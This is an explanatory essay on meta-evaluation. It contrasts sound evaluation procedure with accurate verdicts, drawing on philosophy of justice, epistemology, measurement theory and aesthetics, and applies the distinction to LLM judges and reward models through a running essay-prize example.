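# Sound procedure and accurate judgement of quality: two separate tests of an evaluation

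## Two questions about any evaluation

An evaluation is a judgement of how good something is, such as a score, a ranking, or a choice between two items. Teachers' marks, film critics' star ratings, and the number one computer program assigns to another's output are all evaluations. The philosopher Michael Scriven, in *The Unruly Logic of Evaluation*, uses the word for both the process of determining "merit, worth, or significance" and the product of that process. People can object to either, and answering one objection does not answer the other. They can object that the evaluator reached the verdict improperly, for example because of a conflict of interest or because half the material went unread. Or they can object that the verdict is wrong about how good the thing is.

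Philosophers and educational testers have long worked on versions of this distinction. It now matters in artificial intelligence too, because developers use language models to grade other models' work and then train models on the grades. Checking those grades is a form of meta-evaluation, Scriven's term for the evaluation of evaluations, and it requires asking both whether the grading procedure was sound and whether the grades are accurate.

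### An essay prize

Suppose a foundation runs an essay prize for students, and two hundred enter. The judges use a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria: 40 points for argument, 30 for use of evidence, 20 for clarity and 10 for originality. The organisers remove the entrants' names. Two judges read each essay in full and score it independently before comparing notes. To treat entrants equally, they may not look anything up. An essay's mark is the average of the two totals, and the highest mark wins. Suppose also that one entry really is the best, whatever the judges decide (some philosophers doubt that there is any such fact).

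The judges may do all of this and give the prize to the best essay, which is what the foundation hoped for.

The judges may also follow the whole procedure and pick the wrong essay. Suppose a history of a river port beats a better essay with a case that rests on shipping figures the author invented. The figures look ordinary and the footnotes have the right form, so both judges give the history nearly full marks for evidence. They could not check the figures in the archive because the rules did not allow it.

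The best essay may also win through an unsound procedure. Suppose one judge recognises a former pupil's turns of phrase, reads only the first page and gives the essay 95. The other judge, in a hurry, asks what the first one gave and writes down 94. The essay is in fact the best of the two hundred. The other entrants can fairly complain about how the judges reached their decision, but not about which essay won. If the judges did the same for a former pupil whose essay was mediocre, the other entrants could fairly complain about both the procedure and the result.

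The foundation's announcement would read the same in all four cases. An honest record of how the judges worked would show which cases were handled properly, but somebody would have to go back to the essays, and to the archive in the case of the river port, to find out which verdicts were right.

### Adherence, adequacy and accuracy

When the foundation defends its result by saying that "the procedure was sound", it claims that the judges followed the rules (*adherence*) and that the rules were good ones, in the sense that judges who follow them tend to reach correct verdicts (*adequacy*). A sound procedure needs both. *Accuracy* is a property of the particular verdict. A verdict is accurate if the essay that won is in fact the best, or if an essay that received an 81 deserved that mark.

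An evaluation can easily have adherence without adequacy. If a rubric gave all 100 points for length, judges could apply it perfectly by counting words. Scriven describes a more realistic case, a method for evaluating social programmes that appeared in almost every social science text for decades in the mid-twentieth century. The evaluator identifies the programme's goals, turns them into behaviours that a test can measure, tests the participants, and declares success if they pass. Scriven objects that an evaluator can carry out every step and still fail to learn what the programme is worth. The goals may have been too low, or irrelevant to the people the programme served. The side effects may outweigh the benefits, and a cheaper programme might have done as much. Buyers judge a car or a kettle by whether it meets their needs, not by whether it fulfils its maker's intentions.

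Rules can be adequate even when judges don't adhere to them, because adequacy depends on what would happen if judges followed them.

Adherence and adequacy together do not guarantee accuracy, because an adequate procedure only *tends* to give correct verdicts. Suppose that when judges follow the foundation's rules, the better of two essays gets the higher mark nine times in ten. Then about ten in every hundred comparisons will be wrong, with nobody at fault. The wrong verdict in the river-port case may show that the ban on looking things up is a serious defect, but it could equally be an occasional error by a procedure that does well overall. Only the results of many cases can show whether the procedure is adequate.

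A verdict can also be accurate when neither of the others is present. A lottery among two hundred essays would give the prize to the best one about once in two hundred draws. When a procedure is faulty, following it more closely can make the verdicts less accurate. If one judge had broken the rules by going to the archive, and had found no trace of the shipping figures, the verdict would have been less proper but more accurate.

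Professional evaluators' code partly reflects the distinction between sound procedure and accurate judgement. The third edition of *Program Evaluation Standards*, issued in 2010 by JCSEE, a joint committee on educational evaluation, puts propriety (fairness, disclosure, conflicts of interest) and accuracy in separate groups. But the eight accuracy standards all concern things an evaluator can do or arrange, such as justifying conclusions explicitly, documenting the reasoning and using adequate designs. None requires the conclusion to be true. That is sensible for a code of conduct, since nobody can obey an instruction to be right, but an evaluator could meet all eight standards in good faith and still reach a false conclusion.

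### Justification and truth

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, draw a similar line between a belief that is justified and a belief that is true. On a much-discussed analysis, a person knows something when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) shows why true belief is not enough with the example of William, who flips a coin and feels sure, for no particular reason, that it will land tails. It does land tails, but William only guessed correctly and did not know. The idea goes back at least to Plato's *Theaetetus*, in which Socrates considers a jury that a clever lawyer has tricked into a true opinion. That jury is like the judge who favoured a former pupil and happened to be right. Truth also does not depend on anyone establishing it, since a coin that nobody looks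 at has still landed one way or the other.

Justification in this sense does not require stated reasons. Most people are justified in believing that five plus five is ten, though they have never defended it. Likewise, a judge who writes no comments may have a well-founded verdict. Having good reasons is not enough, however; the belief must rest on them. In the encyclopedia's example, Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then sees a black cat cross the street and decides for that reason that the neighbourhood is dangerous. She has good reason for her belief (*propositional* justification), but she does not hold it for that good reason, so she lacks *doxastic* justification. The essay judge who gives 95 to a former pupil, and afterwards writes a fine paragraph about the essay's argument, is like Ingrid. The paragraph may be entirely correct and still not explain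 the mark. The same problem can arise with any evaluator that gives a *rationale*, meaning the reasons it states for its verdict, and language models give them readily.

Epistemologists disagree about what justifies a belief, and their disagreement bears on the difference between adherence and adequacy. Evidentialists such as Earl Conee and Richard Feldman hold that a belief is justified when it is the attitude that best fits the believer's evidence. Process reliabilists hold that it is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs, a notion very close to adequacy. If a judge faithfully applies a bad rubric and has every reason to trust it, an evidentialist can call the resulting belief justified, but a reliabilist will not, because the process yields too many wrong verdicts.

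The parallel fails in one respect, because justification applies to a belief that somebody holds, and a panel can reach a verdict that none of its members believes. If two judges give an essay 70 and 92 and the panel averages their marks, the official mark is 81, which neither judge thinks is right. One can still ask whether the panel reached the 81 properly and whether 81 is correct.

An evaluation can also follow sound procedure and reach the right verdict by luck, without the procedure being what made the verdict right. Most epistemologists accept that a belief can similarly be justified and true but still fall short of knowledge. In an example from the eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara, thirsty people see a mirage, walk to the spot, and find real water there under a rock. In the same way, a panel can follow the rules and give the prize to an essay because of figures that turn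 out to be false, when the essay is in fact the best of the two hundred because of an argument the judges scarcely noticed.

### Reliability and validity

Measurement theorists, who study tests and scales, distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is how far repeated or parallel measurements agree with one another. Kelley defined validity in 1927 as the question of "whether a test really measures what it purports to measure", a definition reproduced in *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, attribute problems of reliability to random errors, which make results vary when someone repeats the same procedure, and problems of validity to systematic errors, which push results the same way each time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, treat language models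 that grade as measuring instruments, which can be reliable without being valid.

Reliability corresponds only roughly to sound procedure, and validity only roughly to accuracy. The mismatch over reliability matters more, because judges can agree without following a sound procedure. The judges who wrote down 95 and 94 agreed almost perfectly because one copied the other. Two conscientious judges who follow every rule can also end up far apart. A judge in a real student writing contest describes such a case in the Observer-Reporter's *Continued judging*. The two judges had given nearly the same scores across a group of 15 personal essays, except for one unusual entry, which got a 4 from one of them and a 9 out of 10 from the other. The judge who had given the 4 reread it with the rubric and came round to the higher view. Their eventual agreement doesn't show whether the rubric brought out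 a merit that the first reading had missed or the judge was partly swayed by a colleague's confidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* summarises Hasok Chang's account of how scientists chose between early types of thermometer. Thermometers filled with mercury, air or water gave different readings between the freezing and boiling points, and nobody could check which was right without a thermometer already known to be correct. Scientists chose the air thermometer because instruments of that type agreed best with each other. This made it the most consistent type, but not necessarily the one that best tracked the real temperature.

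A little arithmetic shows how far consistency and quality can part. In classical test theory an observed score *X* is the sum of a "true score" *T* and a random error *E*, and reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores:

*reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)*

The name "true score" is misleading because *T* is only the average mark an essay would receive if the panel could score it afresh indefinitely, so it includes any bias the judges show every time. Suppose differences in quality contribute 40 units of variance to the essay marks and random error contributes 20. Reliability is 40/60, or about 0.67. Suppose the judges then also begin to reward length, which is unrelated to quality in these essays, and this adds another 40 units. Reliability rises to 80/100, or 0.8, but the share of the variance that reflects quality falls from 67% to 40%.

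Very unreliable scores cannot be very accurate. If the same essay gets 50 on Monday and 90 on Tuesday, at most one of those marks is right. Highly reliable scores avoid this source of error but can still be systematically wrong.

Validity is closer to adequacy than to the accuracy of a single verdict. Measurement theorists commonly apply the term to an interpretation of scores for a particular use. A mathematics test might be valid for placing pupils in next year's class but not for judging their teachers. Scores that are valid for a purpose can still be wrong about an individual pupil or essay.

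Researchers do not always keep to these meanings. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of language models as graders, includes accuracy among its measures of reliability. "Objective" is also ambiguous. It can mean faithful to the facts or free from personal bias, and an unbiased panel can still be mistaken.

Checking for accuracy also runs into the thermometer problem, which the sociologist Harry Collins called the experimenter's regress. Scientists must know that an apparatus works to know that its result is correct, but to know that it works they must know that it gives correct results. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that scientists escape this circle by reasoned means, such as calibrating the instrument and eliminating possible sources of error. In the essay prize, the foundation can check adherence against its own rulebook, but to check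 adequacy or accuracy it needs some essays whose quality it knows by other means.

### LLM judges and reward models

An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to evaluate a piece of work, usually another model's output. To have one judge the essay prize, the foundation would give it the rubric and an essay and request a mark on each criterion, with reasons. Chehbouni and colleagues, drawing on a survey by Li and others, describe the main variations. The model can score one item at a time, compare two, or rank a list, with or without a reference answer. It can return a score, a ranking or a label, and can add an explanation or suggestions for improvement. Several models can be combined as a jury, or a person can share the work. Developers use LLM judges to measure how well models perform, to label or generate data, and to improve models in training. LLM judges are attractive because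 they cost less than a panel and can mark far more essays.

The instructions are a procedure, so the distinctions above also apply to them. A model may fail to follow the rubric, and a model that follows it may still give the worse essay the higher mark.

A *reward model* is a model whose scores serve to train another model. The common kind takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, with no reasons. Developers usually build it from human choices. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until its numbers predict their picks. If *r(A)* and *r(B)* are the numbers for two answers, the standard formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

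*P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))*

Equal numbers mean an even chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 means a chance of about 88%. The numbers therefore reflect what those people tended to choose, which may not be what was best.

A *generative reward model* writes out its reasons and then gives a verdict, often by working through a rubric. It is much like an LLM judge, and the same model can do both jobs. It counts as a reward model because of how developers use its verdict.

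The model in training, which researchers call the *policy*, writes several answers to the same question, and the reward model scores each one. If four answers receive 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, their average is 0.55. In one common method, the training program subtracts the average from each score, which leaves +0.35, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.35. It then adjusts the policy to make answers like those with positive numbers more probable and answers like those with negative numbers less probable, with larger adjustments for numbers further from zero. The program repeats this over many questions, usually with some limit on how far the policy may drift from its starting point.

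Usually, the policy receives only the reward model's score, without any written rationale. A 0.9 based on careful use of the rubric therefore affects the policy as much as a 0.9 based on the answer's length.

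## Whether quality exists apart from the procedure

An accuracy test needs something to compare verdicts with, so an evaluator first has to decide whether any such thing exists. The essay prize example stipulated that one entry was the best whatever the judges decided. If being the best essay instead meant only winning, the history of the river port would have become the best essay when it won, and the invented shipping figures would not be evidence of a mistake. Only the first case has an *independent standard*, a criterion for the right verdict that someone can state without mentioning the procedure.

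### Cake, trial and wager

The best-known classification of procedures by this feature comes from political philosophy. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, used three small examples to explore what makes a distribution of income just.

Several people want to divide a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. One of them cuts the cake and takes the last piece. The others will leave him the smallest slice, so he does best by cutting evenly. Rawls calls this *perfect procedural justice* because the standard, equal slices, is independent of the procedure, and the procedure is sure to meet it. He sets aside details such as whether the cutter has a steady hand, and he thinks perfect cases are rare, if they exist at all, in matters of much practical interest.

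A criminal trial also has an independent standard, because the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But no set of legal rules always produces that result, which makes the trial an example of *imperfect procedural justice*. A court can follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent person. Rawls attributes such a miscarriage of justice to an unlucky combination of circumstances, with nobody at fault.

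Gambling has no independent standard for a fair result. Suppose four friends start an evening with £20 each and make a series of voluntary bets, with no cheating and no expected gain for anyone. They finish with £65, £10, £5 and nothing. That distribution is fair, as any other result of the bets would have been. In such cases of *pure procedural justice*, the fairness of the result comes entirely from the procedure. Rawls adds that the procedure must actually be carried out. If one friend had instead taken £45 from the others' coats and left them with the same sums, he could not defend himself by pointing out that fair bets might have had the same result.

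*Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in the *Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, uses a lottery as the pure case and groups the cake and the trial together as "impure". This is the more important division for someone planning an accuracy test, because only the cake and the trial have a right answer.

Evaluations fall into the same groups. Marking sums against a correct answer key is a perfect procedure, so showing that a teacher followed it without error shows that her marks are right. If one essay really is the best, judging an essay prize is an imperfect procedure, and the foundation has to check the verdict as well as the judges' conduct. A draw to decide which entrant reads aloud first is a pure procedure, so only the conduct of the draw needs checking. Some prizes, such as a film festival's audience award, are ambiguous. If the award means "the film with the most votes", a correct count settles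 the winner. If it means "the film the audience liked best", the vote can pick the wrong film, for instance because admirers of the last film left to catch trains before voting.

### How the description of a procedure matters

The philosopher Martin Gustafsson objected in 2004 that whether a procedure counts as perfect or imperfect depends on how one specifies it. One can describe a trial as a list of steps in which lawyers call and cross-examine witnesses, the judge excludes hearsay, and the jurors deliberate and vote. A court can complete every step and still convict an innocent person because an honest witness was mistaken. A more demanding description also requires that the evidence be true and complete and that the jurors draw the correct conclusion from it. A court that does all this cannot convict an innocent person, so every wrongful conviction counts as a departure from the procedure.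 The trial has become "perfect" without any change in what happens in courtrooms. Cutting a cake can likewise become an imperfect procedure. If the procedure is only "cut the cake and take the last piece", a clumsy cutter can follow it and produce unequal slices.

The objection succeeds against anyone who treats "perfect" and "imperfect" as fixed properties of cakes and trials. But the demanding description has a cost. Jurors can follow an instruction to ignore hearsay, but an instruction to reach the correct conclusion gives them nothing to do. Nor could anyone check whether they had followed it without first finding out who committed the crime, so a test of adherence would turn into a test of accuracy. An evaluator can avoid this by allowing into the description only steps that people can follow, and observers can check, without knowing the right result. Under that restriction the trial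 is imperfect, and so, strictly, is the cake. (Process reliabilists face a related difficulty, the generality problem, over which description of a belief-forming process to use when they judge its reliability.)

The objection does not apply to the pure case. A procedure is perfect if it always hits a target and imperfect if it sometimes misses, and a new description of its steps can change which of the two it is. A lottery has no target. The organisers' description of the drum, the tickets and the blindfold fixes what counts as a proper draw, and so who the winner is, but no amount of detail will identify a person who ought to have won. To introduce an independent standard, they would have to change the lottery's purpose. For example, a hospital that drew lots for a scarce drug as a way of getting it to the sickest patient would be using a highly imperfect procedure.

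### Final rulings that are wrong

Some legal scholars deny that even a trial has a correct outcome independent of its procedure. Morss, in *Crime Stories* (2004), argues that the trial is a case of pure procedural justice. He claims that nobody can assess the truth of a verdict from outside the legal process, so the outcome is correct if the procedure is correct. He allows that journalists and the public may properly seek "other kinds of truth about real events", as they did in the Australian case of Azaria Chamberlain, but he thinks the court's task is to establish a procedural truth of its own.

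The Chamberlain case is awkward for Morss. In 1982 a jury convicted Lindy Chamberlain of murdering her baby, although she had always said that a dingo took the child from their campsite. Searchers later found the baby's jacket, experts came to doubt the forensic evidence, and in 1988 an appeal court quashed the conviction. If the 1982 trial followed correct procedure, Morss has to say that its verdict was right and that the opposite verdict in 1988 was right too. He could reply that the later procedure displaced the earlier one. But the people who reopened the case were asking whether the evidence showed that she had killed her child in 1980, and a change of procedure could not alter what happened at the campsite.

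Poama (2012), in *The Globalization of What?*, gives a more general reason for siding with Rawls. He thinks that pure procedures suit the choice of first principles, when people have not yet committed to any standard, but that justifying a particular judgement requires appealing to an existing goal. A sports judge, for example, defends a decision with reasons that serve the competition's aim of having the best contender win. This argument will not persuade someone who denies that trials aim at the truth, but it fits what courts do when they hear an appeal on fresh evidence.

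Morss is right that a verdict has a force that an outsider's opinion lacks. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explains how a verdict can have that force and still be wrong. People can play many games without an official scorer, because they can apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree. If they appoint a scorer whose word is final, disputes end sooner, and "the score is what the scorer says it is" becomes true in the sense that only the scorer's figure counts. But the scorer's duty is still to apply the same scoring rule. If a drunken scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though the ruling is wrong.

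Hart contrasts this with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer in that game cannot make a mistake, because there is nothing to get right. A cricket player who says "that was no run" is applying the scoring rule unofficially, whereas a player of scorer's discretion who says it could only be predicting the scorer's announcement. Similarly, a critic who says that a rival essay was better than the river-port history is judging the essays' quality, not predicting that the judges will change their minds.

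Hart also accepts that a rule has a core of settled meaning and a fringe where the scorer has to choose. In the essay rubric, invented figures plainly count against an entry under "use of evidence", but there may be no settled answer to whether a well-chosen anecdote deserves 20 or 24 of the 30 points. The same prize can therefore have an independent standard for some comparisons but not for others.

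The word "discretion" tends to hide these differences. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, sets out three meanings that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave it: a decision may require judgement, it may be one that no other official can reverse, or the person deciding may not be bound by any standard set by the relevant authority. A sergeant whose lieutenant tells him to take the five most experienced men on patrol has to use judgement, and he can choose the wrong men even if nobody reviews his choice. He could not make that mistake if he had been told to take any five. Essay judges whose decision is final can usually make the same kind of mistake as the sergeant, because they too have a standard to meet.

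A ruling that is both final and mistaken can look like a contradiction. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) traces the puzzle to the philosopher John Searle, who held that an umpire's "You're out" both reports a fact and brings one about. Ruiter, a legal theorist, objected that if declaring a defendant guilty makes him guilty, a false verdict becomes true. He therefore separated the guilt that a verdict creates within the institution from the facts outside it. *Final But Not Infallible* instead separates two discussions. In one, the judge ends the dispute between the parties by declaring a result. In the other, the judge asserts, to anyone who doubts it, that the result is right. On either account, the essay judges create a prizewinner by announcing one, but they can be wrong that the winner wrote the best essay.

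### Ideal judges

Actual scorers and juries can be drunk or misled, but perhaps a good essay is simply one that ideal judges, with unlimited time, full information and no favourites, would call good. Quality would then depend on their judgement rather than exist independently of it. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates raises the same doubt about piety when he asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them.

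The British philosopher Crispin Wright, in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), and earlier papers, turned this into a contrast about best opinions, meaning judgements that people make in the best conditions for making them. Applied to essays, two people might both accept that

*if conditions are ideal, then an essay is good if and only if the judge judges it good*

and still disagree about why it is true. If best opinions *track* goodness, ideal judges agree with the facts because they are excellent at detecting them. If best opinions *determine* goodness, the two agree because the judging settles what the facts are.

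Wright set demanding requirements for the determining view. People must be able to know by reflection alone that the equation holds, and to spell out the ideal conditions without falling back on "whatever it takes to get the answer right", which would make the equation true of any subject. (The demanding description of the trial relied on the same trick.) Whether the ideal conditions hold must not depend on the facts in question, and there must be no better explanation of why judgement and fact agree. Colour is a promising candidate, since it is plausible that being red just is looking red to normal observers in good light. Shape is a weaker candidate, because an observer who is to judge a shape well has to look from several positions while the object keeps its shape, so the ideal conditions already include a fact about shape.

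A panel's accuracy can be tested whether the opinions of ideal judges determine an essay's quality or only track it. Even if they determine it, a hurried panel can reach a different verdict from the one ideal judges would have reached. The two views differ over what counts as evidence. If ideal judges only track quality, it makes sense to ask whether even they were mistaken, and to look for evidence other than opinion. If their opinions determine quality, the most anyone can do is compare the panel with better-placed judges.

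### Hume's true judges

Readers of David Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) disagree about which of these views he held. Hume starts from the idea that beauty is a feeling in the observer, not a quality of the thing itself, which seems to make everyone's taste equally good. Yet he thinks it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal. He tries to reconcile these ideas by appealing to the judgement of good critics.

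Hume sets five requirements for a true judge. Delicacy lets the critic notice every ingredient of a work, however faint. Practice in the art includes studying the same work more than once, because a first look is hasty and confused. Comparison of many works shows which excellences are common and which are rare. Freedom from prejudice requires critics to forget any friendship or quarrel with the author and take the point of view of the work's intended audience. Good sense keeps prejudice in check and lets the critic see how the parts of a work fit together and whether it achieves its purpose. Hume writes that the joint verdict of such critics is "the true standard of taste and beauty".

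On one reading, the joint verdict of true judges constitutes merit. Hume says that it *is* the standard, and since he has denied that beauty lies in things, true judges who agree seem to have nothing left to get wrong. On the other reading, their verdict is only very good evidence of merit. Hume says that nature has fitted certain qualities in objects to produce the feeling of beauty, and he retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one detects a slight taste of leather and the other of iron. The company laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The men had detected something that was in the wine, and Hume adds that their taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the barrel.

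The key confirms that there were traces of leather and iron in the wine, but it doesn't show whether the wine was good or how much a trace of iron should count against it. Similarly, the archive can prove that an essayist invented the shipping figures, but it can't settle how many of the 30 points the essay should lose. The story therefore supports the tracking view for a work's features, but leaves open whether the view also holds for its merit.

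The reading on which the judges' verdict constitutes merit must also avoid circularity. If people can recognise true judges only by their liking for good poems, the judges' verdicts cannot explain what makes a poem good. Practice and freedom from prejudice are easy to check independently, because one can find out how much a critic has read and who his friends are without knowing which poems are good. Good sense is harder to establish without that knowledge.

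Hume allows that some comparisons of merit have no answer. True judges may differ because of temperament or the customs of their age and country. A man may like Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume blames none of these preferences. If merit consists in the joint verdict of true judges, and they divide over two essays in this way, then neither essay is better, and a panel that prefers one has made no mistake.

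### Democracy and science

Political philosophers have a similar dispute about democratic decisions. David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), defends *epistemic proceduralism*. He holds that some decisions are better than others by a standard independent of the vote, and that democratic procedures have authority partly because they tend to find the better ones, at least more often than chance would. If fairness were all that mattered, he argues, a coin toss would do as well as an election. A particular law can still be legitimate when it is mistaken, much as a jury's honest error can bind the jailer. Estlund's democracy is therefore an imperfect procedure in Rawls's sense. (The moral value of fair procedure in itself is a further matter.)

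In *Democratic Legitimacy* (2009), Fabienne Peter defends *pure epistemic proceduralism*, which takes knowledge into account without judging decisions by a standard independent of the procedure. On this view, a decision is legitimate if it comes from deliberation that was fair both politically and in how it treated people as sources of knowledge. Peter draws on the philosopher of science Helen Longino. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Longino thinks productive criticism requires a community to have places where people can criticise, some shared standards, a readiness to change in response to criticism, and equal intellectual authority among qualified members. An observer can check all of these without knowing which decision was correct.

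Suppose a town deliberates in this way about a flood wall and builds it half a metre too low. Estlund can say that the decision was legitimate but wrong. Peter can treat the flood as a reason to reopen the discussion, but her account of legitimacy does not use the idea that the decision was wrong from the start. That seems to leave something out, because the river determines how high the wall needs to be, however the town deliberates. Her view is more plausible for how riverside and hilltop residents should share the cost, where it is harder to say what would make an answer correct other than people having reached it fairly. Newey (2012) doubts that any of Rawls's three categories gives a satisfactory account of procedural justice, and objects that the imperfect kind assumes justice could have an authoritative source other than procedures.

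Philosophers of science similarly distinguish *product objectivity*, a result's faithfulness to the facts, from *process objectivity*, which research has if, for example, scientists keep personal bias out of it and open it to criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heather Douglas thinks the various senses of objectivity have no common core, although they can support one another.

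The philosopher Paul Feyerabend gave an extreme example of sound procedure supporting the wrong conclusion. In his telling, the Catholic Church had better arguments than Galileo by the standards of seventeenth-century science. Telescopes were unreliable for observing the heavens, and nobody had seen the shift in the stars' positions that a moving Earth should cause. Galileo, he argued, made progress by breaking the rules of good reasoning. Whether or not this is fair to the Church, the story makes sense only because the Earth's motion does not depend on who argued properly.

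Other philosophers stress that scientists never compare a theory with bare facts. Thomas Kuhn argued that what scientists observe depends partly on the theories they already hold. If he is right, no check on a scientific result is free of theory. But it would not follow that there are no facts for the result to get right, and Morss's argument about trials depends on that further step.

### A test for an independent standard

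An evaluator can check whether an accuracy test makes sense by trying to describe, without contradiction, a perfectly run procedure that returns the wrong result. The wording matters, as Gustafsson's objection shows. The description should include only steps that people can follow and check without knowing the right result, since otherwise any wrong result could be counted as a mistake in following the procedure. If such a description is possible, the evaluation has a standard independent of its procedure.

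If a sound procedure cannot give a wrong result, the reason may be that its steps guarantee the right one, as when an ideal cutter divides a cake, or that there is no right result apart from the steps, as in a lottery. To tell which, the evaluator can ask whether a result could be right if nobody had run the procedure. Equal slices would be fair even if the cake had fallen apart that way, but a lottery has no winning ticket until someone draws one.

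A teacher marking arithmetic can follow the procedure perfectly and still get the wrong result. If a pupil writes that 7 × 8 is 56, but the answer key has a misprint and gives 54, a teacher who follows the key will mark the answer wrong. With a correct key and a teacher who never slips, marking would never give a wrong result, but there would still be an independent standard, because 56 was the right answer before anyone marked it.

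The river-port history is already an example of such an error in judging essays, since the judges followed every rule and chose the worse essay. It is harder to describe an error when neither essay contains a false claim, one is bold and uneven, the other is modest and polished, and well-informed critics remain divided. Someone can still say that the panel chose wrongly if they think critics only track merit, but not if they think the critics' joint verdict constitutes merit. An accuracy test is easier to defend if it excludes such pairs or at least reports them separately. A sceptic about merit could also object that a coherent description of error shows only how people think about essays, not that any essay is really better than another. This objection is easiest to answer when the judgement depends on something that can be checked, such as whether the figures exist.

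Suppose lottery organisers mix two hundred tickets and a blindfolded child draws number 137. That would not be the wrong number even if its holder were rich and another entrant badly needed the money. If the announcer misreads it as 131, the announcement is wrong only because it differs from the draw, and the misreading is an error in the procedure. An auditor can check the tickets, the mixing and the reading of the number, but has no separate accuracy test to run.

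## How a sound procedure can miss quality

If some essays really are better than others, an essay panel, unlike a lottery, can pick the wrong winner even when careful judges follow good rules. No procedure for judging essays is right every time. Evidence can be misleading, written criteria can leave out something that matters, and judges can combine sensible marks in a way that puts the wrong essay first.

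### Ordinary error when excellence is rare

Suppose a panel has to pass or reject each of 1,000 competition entries, of which 100 are excellent. It passes 90% of the excellent entries and 10% of the rest, so 90 excellent entries pass along with 90 of the other 900. Half of the 180 entries that pass are therefore not excellent, even though nobody has broken a rule.

The panel is right about 900 of the 1,000 entries (90 correct passes and 810 correct rejections), so the organisers could truthfully advertise it as 90% accurate. But a panel that rejected every entry unread would also be 90% accurate. Only 10 of the 820 rejected entries are excellent, so a rejection is almost always right, while a pass is right only half the time.

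If *p* is the share of entries that are excellent, *s* the share of excellent entries that pass, and *f* the share of other entries that pass, then

*share of passes that are excellent = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))*

With *s* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.1, this share is 90% when half the entries are excellent, 50% when a tenth are, and about 8% when one in a hundred is. Most of the passes given by the same judges, working equally well, can therefore be right or wrong depending on the proportion of excellent entries.

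The panel was arguably never adequate for this job, because a procedure that is good enough for discarding weak entries may not be good enough for certifying excellent ones. The organisers could send the 180 passes to a second panel with the same error rates. Extra stages change the number and kind of mistakes without removing them all. If the two panels' errors are independent, the second passes 81 of the excellent entries and 9 of the others, so nine in ten of the final passes are right, but the two panels together have turned away 19 of the 100 excellent entries. And if the weak entries got through because they share an appealing feature, such as a confident style, the second panel may well pass most of them again.

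### Careful judges with misleading evidence

The arithmetic doesn't explain why a panel passes a weak entry. In the river-port case, the evidence misled the judges, who had no sign that the author had invented the shipping figures.

Epistemologists discuss a more extreme example. Descartes imagined a powerful demon who deceives a person about the whole outside world. In the early 1980s Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen asked readers to compare an ordinary person with a victim of such a demon. The victim has exactly the same experiences and apparent memories, and reasons from them just as carefully. The ordinary person's beliefs are mostly true and the victim's are almost all false. Yet many people think the victim is no less justified, because both responded to the same evidence in the same way. Philosophers call this the *new evil demon problem* for reliabilists, because the victim's ways of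 forming beliefs are unreliable in the demon's world.

Suppose two judges in different cities mark identical essays. The figures cited in the first essay are in the archive, but the author made up those in the second. Both judges read with equal care, reason in the same way and give 88. The first mark may be right while the second is much too high, but no inspection of the judges' work could tell the two marks apart.

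Unlike the demon's victim, the judge deceived by forged figures has an adequate procedure, because judges who follow it still usually pick the better essay when a single forgery appears among honest entries. In the demon's world, blameless people go wrong nearly every time. A prize's rules that work well among honest entrants would become less adequate if forgery became common, even if the judges applied them exactly as before.

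Some reliabilists reply that the victim has an excuse, which is less than a justification. Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory, later distinguished *strong* justification, which requires a reliable process, from *weak* justification, which a person can have by using an unreliable process blamelessly. Either account may be right about a deceived judge, but the mark is still too high. The foundation could require judges to check sources, which would have exposed the shipping figures. But a more determined forger could plant a false ledger in the archive, and the judges would then have to authenticate that too. Checking has to stop somewhere, and the evidence judges rely on at that point could be misleading.

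### Features that do not guarantee a quality

Even with complete and honest evidence, a list of criteria may not capture what makes a work good. In *Aesthetic Concepts*, the philosopher Frank Sibley (1959) argues that such lists have limits, and he separates two kinds of remark about art. Anyone with ordinary sight and intelligence can see that a painting uses pale blues and greens, but it takes some sensitivity to see that it is serene or lacks balance. Sibley calls words such as "serene" aesthetic terms. He calls the sensitivity taste, by which he means the ability to notice such qualities, not personal liking.

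Sibley accepts that aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features. A vase may be delicate because of its pastel shades and curving lines. But he denies that any set of ordinary features guarantees that a vase is delicate. The word "square" has strict conditions, four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" has looser ones, such as being able to master facts or solve chess problems. The list is open-ended, but each item counts only in favour of intelligence, and a person with enough of them is undeniably intelligent. "Delicate" lacks even loose conditions. Someone who hears that a vase is pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled still cannot be sure that it is delicate, because pale colours and slim lines are equally typical of insipid or anaemic things. Similarly, the regular metre that gives one poem its power makes another monotonous.

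Ordinary features can rule out an aesthetic term. A painting that consists only of a few bars of very pale blue and grey on a fawn ground cannot be garish. A checklist of ordinary features could therefore exclude some entries from a prize for delicate vases, but no score on it would prove that a vase was delicate.

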